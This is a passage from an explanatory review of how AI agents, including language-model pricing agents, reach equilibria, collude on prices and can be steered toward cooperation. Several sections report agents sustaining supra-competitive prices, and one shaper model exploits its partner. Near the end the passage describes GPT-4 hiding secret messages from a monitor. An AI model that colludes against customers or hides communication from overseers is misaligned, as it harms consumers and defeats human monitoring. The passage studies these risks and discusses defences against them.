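If the rival never reacts, undercutting is profitable in every round, so the high price is not an equilibrium. If one cut makes both sellers return to a price of 1.47 forever, the high price is an equilibrium for sellers whose discount factor δ is at least (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. With a milder punishment, sellers must be more patient, meaning the minimum δ is higher.

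Calvano and colleagues' sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. For a seller, a situation can be the prices that both sellers charged last time. After each round, the algorithm moves its estimate for the price it chose towards

profit this round + δ × (estimated value of the best price in the new situation).

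At first, each seller tries prices largely at random. As it experiments less, it becomes more predictable to its rival. If one seller has learned to answer low prices with low prices, the other finds that a price cut brings a good profit once but lower profits afterward, so its estimate for undercutting falls and its estimate for keeping the price high rises. The same process works in the other direction. Calvano and colleagues found that the sellers settled on high prices and strategies that resembled reward and punishment, in which the response to a price cut faded over several rounds. Neither algorithm had instructions to collude or any way to communicate except through prices.

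Critics have questioned how much this reveals about real markets. Fish and colleagues recount the objections that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and that competitors can easily exploit the resulting algorithm. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the outcome also depended on how the algorithm experiments and on whether both sellers use the same one.

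Bichler and colleagues also found high prices that are hard to explain as punishment. They ran seven learning algorithms against each other in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. In 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB, prices ended near the competitive level. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed close to the maximum. UCB estimates the value of each price from its own past profits and does not track the rival's price or plan ahead. Bichler and colleagues calculated that the two UCB sellers could gain 217 profit units by changing their prices unilaterally, compared with at most 7.1 in nearly all the other markets. Judged round by round, the UCB sellers were far from equilibrium because they had not learned that undercutting would increase their profits.

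Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. This fits collusion better than it fits a gain in efficiency, which should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. But margins don't show how a competitor would have responded to a price cut, so the study can't establish that the stations were in a collusive equilibrium.

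### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without lengthy training, which removes one practical objection to Calvano and colleagues' result. Fish and colleagues asked two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and write notes to themselves but could not communicate with each other, and Fish and colleagues did not tell them the competitor was an AI. Prices rose above the one-round equilibrium of 1.47. They were highest when the prompt stressed profit, and lower when it included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

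The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did.

If agents always responded to price cuts as they did on average, undercutting would be profitable and the high price would not be an equilibrium. With the profit-focused prompt, an agent lowered its next price by about 10% of a competitor's price cut, and about 48% of any change in its own price carried over to the following round. A lasting cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would therefore eventually lower the other seller's price by only about 0.05. The undercutter would still earn about 39 per round, more than the 33.8 from keeping its price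 high. However, the averages come from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a harsher response.

Two further tests by Fish and colleagues point the same way, but neither is conclusive. When they paired agents with different prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its competitor. A full test would compare its profit with what it would have earned by matching the competitor's high price. In the other test, they told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. If only the threat of future punishment keeps sellers from undercutting, they should become more tempted to undercut as they grow less patient, as the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts for the less patient of two sellers. But the instruction did not say how impatient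 to be, and mildly impatient sellers could still sustain a high price.

Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on what the agents see. Some of their language-model agents set a price every round after viewing a full record of both sellers' recent prices. Copies of these agents kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Other agents received a summary of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Copies of these agents drifted towards the competitive price. In tests that changed one feature at a time, prices fell most when Bichler and colleagues hid the competitor's prices or replaced the full record with a summary. Results varied widely between runs, but the effect makes sense if high prices depend on each seller noticing and responding to the other's moves.

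One of their runs shows how agents can keep prices high without being in equilibrium. A language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round with no sales. The model matched the rule's price from the third round onwards, so both made sales and prices climbed to the maximum, where the two sellers split the profit equally. The model could have earned more by slightly undercutting the rule in one round, which would have won it every customer and made the rule lower its price by a step. If the model had matched that lower price in the next round, the rule would have raised its price again. Alternating this way would have earned the model about three-quarters of the market's profit instead of half.

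Another algorithm exploited a language model's high prices by staying one or two price steps below them, and it collected 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about a fifth of the way from cost to the maximum. The high prices were therefore vulnerable to a competitor that learned quickly. The 71% share does not by itself prove that undercutting was the better strategy, because the combined profit shrank.

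In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report clearer signs of punishment in a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. Each agent's payoff is its own quantity multiplied by 15 minus the total quantity. In the one-round equilibrium, each agent chooses 5 and earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1, but if the agents are sellers, their customers get less and pay more. Two Gemini Pro agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the experimenters then forced one agent up to 5.625, the other raised its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back.

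An agent that chooses 5.625 while the other chooses 3.75 earns 31.6, which is 3.5 more than it would earn that round by cooperating. Each later round in which both agents return to 5 earns the deviator 3.1 less than cooperating would, so two rounds of punishment would outweigh the gain. The threat of punishment could deter cheating early in the game but not in the last round, when no punishment can follow. The agents knew how many rounds there were, and they raised their quantities in the final two. If both agents expect cheating in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore to choose 5 in every round, and the agents were not playing it.

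Part of the agents' strategy may also have come from Yao and colleagues' prompts. In a companion game about bidding for a resource, the researchers' prompt told agents that everyone would benefit from lower bids, and instructed them to signal cooperation and punish an opponent that exploited them. When the prompt only asked agents to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, the agents changed their behaviour very slowly.

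Researchers disagree about whether to call such results collusion. Fish and colleagues define it broadly as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design, so they do not need to prove an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning, and add that high prices may come from shifting patterns that never settle into a fixed equilibrium. Customers pay more in either case, but whether the high prices are an equilibrium affects how long they are likely to last. A competitor that learns to undercut can break up a pattern that rests on the sellers' mistakes, but undercutting would be unprofitable in a true collusive equilibrium.

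## Ways to steer agents toward better equilibria

No agent can escape a bad equilibrium alone, so steering agents toward a better one requires changing what they expect of each other or what they gain from each choice. Proposals range from letting agents talk to changing how they learn.

### Talking before acting

Communication works best when agents agree about which equilibrium is better. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter announces "stag" and the second believes it, the second's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes stag the announcer's best choice too. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing. With their payoffs, a hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does, so the announcer also has no reason to lie.

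In Chicken, each driver wants to convince the other that it will go straight. Both can say so, and either can pretend not to hear or believe the other, so they may crash however much they talk. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, talk does not help, because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Whether talk helps also depends on whether agents do what they say. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on a Stag Hunt, with each group made up of identical copies of one model. The hunt succeeds if enough agents choose stag. An agent that chooses stag gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while an agent that chooses hare gets 2 either way, so stag is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 50%. Agents took turns to announce and justify their moves. For some "corrupted" agents, software reversed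 the move before anyone else saw it, and the model wrote a new justification for the reversed move. The other agents did not know which agents were corrupted.

In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate fell from 97% with one corrupted agent to 12% with four. Much of this fall came directly from the software reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and four choices are reversed, only one stag hunter is left. Even with four corrupted agents, at least three of the five chose stag before the software intervened in 78% of rounds. The honest agents were arguably too trusting, since in this condition they earned 1.44 on average, less than the 2 they would have earned by always hunting hare. Because the software changed messages and moves together, the experiment cannot show how much damage false messages would do alone.

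### Following a shared signal

Agents that disagree about which equilibrium is better can let a signal decide. Dafoe and colleagues' version of Chicken shows how much this can help:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Go straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the drivers have no signal and choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability *s*, a driver's expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5*s* from swerving and 1.5*s* from going straight. These are equal when *s* = 1/2, so there is an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time. They crash in 25% of games, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75.

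Now suppose both drivers see a coin toss that decides who swerves. They never crash, and each earns 1 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the driver who should swerve would get 0 instead of 0.5 by going straight, and the driver who should go straight would get 1 instead of 1.5 by swerving. This is a correlated equilibrium. No arrangement could give the drivers more in total, because no outcome in the table adds up to more than 2.

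The agents still need to see the same coin flip and agree on what to do for each result, which separately built agents may not have arranged. When the payoffs are lopsided, their principals may also disagree about how to weight the coin.

### Making commitments

In Chicken, a driver who can prove that it will go straight, for instance by visibly locking its steering wheel, leaves the other with no better option than to swerve. A one-sided commitment settles the game, but in favour of whoever makes it. Both drivers therefore want to commit first, and they crash if they commit at the same time. The ability to commit also makes threats more credible.

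In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can give the other a reason to cooperate by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player can then choose only between mutual cooperation, worth 1, and mutual defection, worth 0. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't provide this incentive, because the other player still gains by defecting.

Software agents might make conditional promises by showing each other their code. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's before it chooses. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cautions that such commitments are unreliable if agents cannot inspect all the code or someone can change it afterwards. Both problems apply to language models, whose behaviour depends on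 billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

Another option is to enforce cooperation from outside. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. All the models defected when they played a game only once. The paper then compared four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, play with changing partners whose records are visible, a mediator that can act for the players, and contracts that transfer payoffs between players.

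Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose a mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it gives a player 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. A contract can make cooperating the best choice whatever the other player does. If a lone defector has to pay its victim 2, the defector ends up with only 1 and the victim with 2, so each player does better by cooperating.

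Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models, while repetition became much less effective when partners varied. Yet Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support, in equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The mechanisms therefore differ largely in equilibrium selection. For example, permanent defection remains an equilibrium under repetition, while the contract above removes any reason to defect.

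*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies commitment in bank runs, which resemble a Stag Hunt because leaving money in the bank is safe only if enough others do the same. In each run, fifteen copies of a model acted as depositors over twelve rounds. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of runs when depositors could not communicate or make agreements. The failure rate fell to 26% when they could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing.

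Coalitions worked best in some settings, but when lenders decided in turn whether to renew a loan, unpaid agreements proposed by the borrower produced better results. Paying agents to commit attracted fewer early commitments than either unpaid method. Early commitments mattered because each withdrawal weakened the bank and gave others a reason to leave. Coalition members could also see each other's positions, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than the commitments themselves.

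### Making failure less costly

Principals who cannot settle which equilibrium their agents will play may still be able to reduce the harm from a clash. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) on safe Pareto improvements, in which the principals jointly change their agents' instructions so that neither principal ends up worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

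Suppose two companies' agents negotiate with the payoffs of Chicken, and a lawsuit follows if neither agent swerves. The companies agree to replace lawsuits with arbitration, which is worth 0.4 to each company instead of 0, but tell their agents to treat arbitration as no better than a lawsuit. The agents then negotiate exactly as before. If each agent swerves half the time, a quarter of their negotiations end in arbitration, and each company's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

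However, each company can gain by secretly telling its own agent the truth. Against an opponent that still swerves half the time, an agent that always goes straight earns 0.95. If both agents go straight, each company gets only 0.4. The companies therefore need some way to verify each other's instructions.

### Agreeing on principles

Developers could also agree in advance on how their agents should choose between equilibria. Hammond and colleagues discuss one principle, symmetry, under which the choice should not depend on arbitrary labels. In the Cat and Dog game, this would stop Alice from assuming that "light on" means "cat", and she would remove the wall instead. Symmetry does not help in the Stag Hunt, where both equilibria treat the hunters alike.

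Bargaining theory offers principles for dividing gains. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the lopsided concert game, both select a fair coin toss, which gives each player 75% of its best possible payoff. Measuring one player's payoffs in different units changes neither result, which is an advantage over maximising the total or helping the worse-off player.

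However, the two solutions can select different outcomes in other games, and each has a drawback. Under the Nash solution, improving one of the available outcomes can leave a player worse off. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the result. Reasonable principals could therefore prefer different rules.

Stastny and colleagues designed their norm-adaptive agents for such disagreements. Each agent accepts a set of welfare functions and starts by following one of them. If its partner appears to follow a different one, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes its partner only if the partner's behaviour looks like defection. In their experiments with the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets did not overlap.

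A flexible agent can leave its principal worse off. Suppose the row player's agent accepts both Bach, worth 4 to row and 1 to column, and Stravinsky, worth 2 to each. If the column player's agent accepts only Stravinsky, the row player's agent settles for that. The column player's principal therefore gains by building a stubborn agent, and the row player's principal has the same incentive to build one that accepts only Bach. If both do so, they get nothing, so choosing between a flexible agent and a stubborn one is itself a game of Chicken.

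These agents also had to know their partner's rewards, and they chose from a short list of welfare functions that programmers had supplied. Language models could discuss their principles, but a stubborn agent could claim to hold whichever principle benefited it.

### Changing how agents learn

Another approach, called opponent shaping, trains agents to influence how their partners learn. LOLA is an early example. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that opponent shaping had not yet meaningfully transferred to language-model agents, and neither had methods in which agents learn to reward each other for cooperating. Researchers have since begun to apply opponent shaping to small models.

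Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B as a shaper and another as an ordinary learner. The learner updated its strategy after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games and was trained to maximise its total reward across all five, so it could learn to give up reward early if this improved its partner's later behaviour. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, runs consistently ended with both hunting stag, and each agent's average payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96.

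The same method led to exploitation when the agents' interests conflicted. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. The partner could have secured at least 1 by always defecting, so it was not playing an equilibrium strategy. In Chicken, the shaper got its partner to swerve almost every time. When the experimenters raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its partner to cooperate instead. Whether shaping benefits the partner therefore depends on what the shaper's developer rewards.

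Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from every family they tested greedy. Such training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected for the agent, and the size of this surprise is called the advantage. Their method, Advantage Alignment, also considers the partner's advantage. It reinforces an action roughly in proportion to

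own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × (discounted sum of own past advantages),

where β sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has been doing better than expected, this term favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing worse, the term favours actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

In a negotiation game, Qwen 2.5 7B agents trained this way earned 41.6 per round when playing each other, compared with 27.5 when greedy agents played each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0. Agents trained to maximise the joint total earned 49.9 when playing each other, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

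Advantage Alignment is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Training also requires the partner's reward information, which competing developers may refuse to share. Piche and colleagues paired trained agents only within matching runs, so their results do not show whether separately trained agents would cooperate.

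In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to remove the selection problem by making the equilibrium unique. Their method uses entropy regularisation, which gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. If this bonus is strong enough relative to the agents' influence on each other, only one equilibrium remains. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE raised scores by an average of 4.3 percentage points when it adjusted the agents' prompts and 8.5 points when it fine-tuned the models. Xie and colleagues treat the uniqueness condition mainly as a design principle, because it can be stricter than necessary for language models.

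A unique equilibrium need not be a good one, as a simple version of the idea shows. Suppose each hunter in Dafoe and colleagues' Stag Hunt chooses stag with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*τ*)),

where *d* = 2.2*p* − 1.2 is the expected gain from choosing stag over hare, *p* is the probability that the other hunter chooses stag, and *τ* sets how random the choices are. When *τ* is above 0.55, there is only one equilibrium. At *τ* = 0.6, each hunter chooses stag just 26% of the time, so randomness has pushed them towards the safer but worse outcome. DICE is more elaborate and lets the amount of randomness vary between agents and situations, but its benchmark gains come from teams working on shared tasks. They do not show that it would select a good equilibrium between agents whose principals disagree.

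### Making collusion harder

Preventing collusion means stopping agents from sustaining an outcome they prefer. One way is to make undercutting more profitable. In the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues studied, permanent punishment can sustain the monopoly price if the sellers' discount factor is at least 0.39. Suppose the platform promotes any seller that cuts its price, and the extra sales raise the one-round profit of undercutting from 41.2 to 60. The minimum discount factor then rises to (60 − 33.8)/(60 − 22.3), or about 0.7, so only more patient sellers can keep prices high.

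Hammond and colleagues cite a machine-learning scheme of this general kind for the "buy box", the offer a shopping site displays most prominently. The details of such rules matter, because researchers have documented algorithmic collusion over buy-box placement on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

Restricting prices to larger steps can also obstruct collusion, according to other work that Hammond and colleagues cite, but it could backfire by making undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers make a profit of 1 per sale and split the customers equally, so each earns 0.5 per customer in the market. If one seller undercuts the other, it wins all the customers. Cutting its price by 0.1 raises its profit to 0.9 per customer, but if the smallest possible cut is 0.6, its profit falls to 0.4.

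Regulators could instead change how the algorithms learn. Hammond and colleagues report that researchers have reduced collusion by making algorithms learn separately or by intervening during training. In experiments with language models, hiding competitors' prices led to lower prices, but prices are hard to hide in markets where customers need to compare offers.

Language models may also collude through hidden messages. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed secret messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. Paraphrasing the agents' messages might disrupt this, but watermarks, which also hide information in text, have proved surprisingly resistant to paraphrasing.

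Many tools that help agents cooperate would also help them collude. A contract that punishes defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma could equally punish a seller for cutting its price. Dafoe and colleagues warned of this in 2020, but they still expected widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm, partly because gains in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out when everyone has them. Gains in the ability to collude do not cancel out, because the customers it harms are not party to the agreement.
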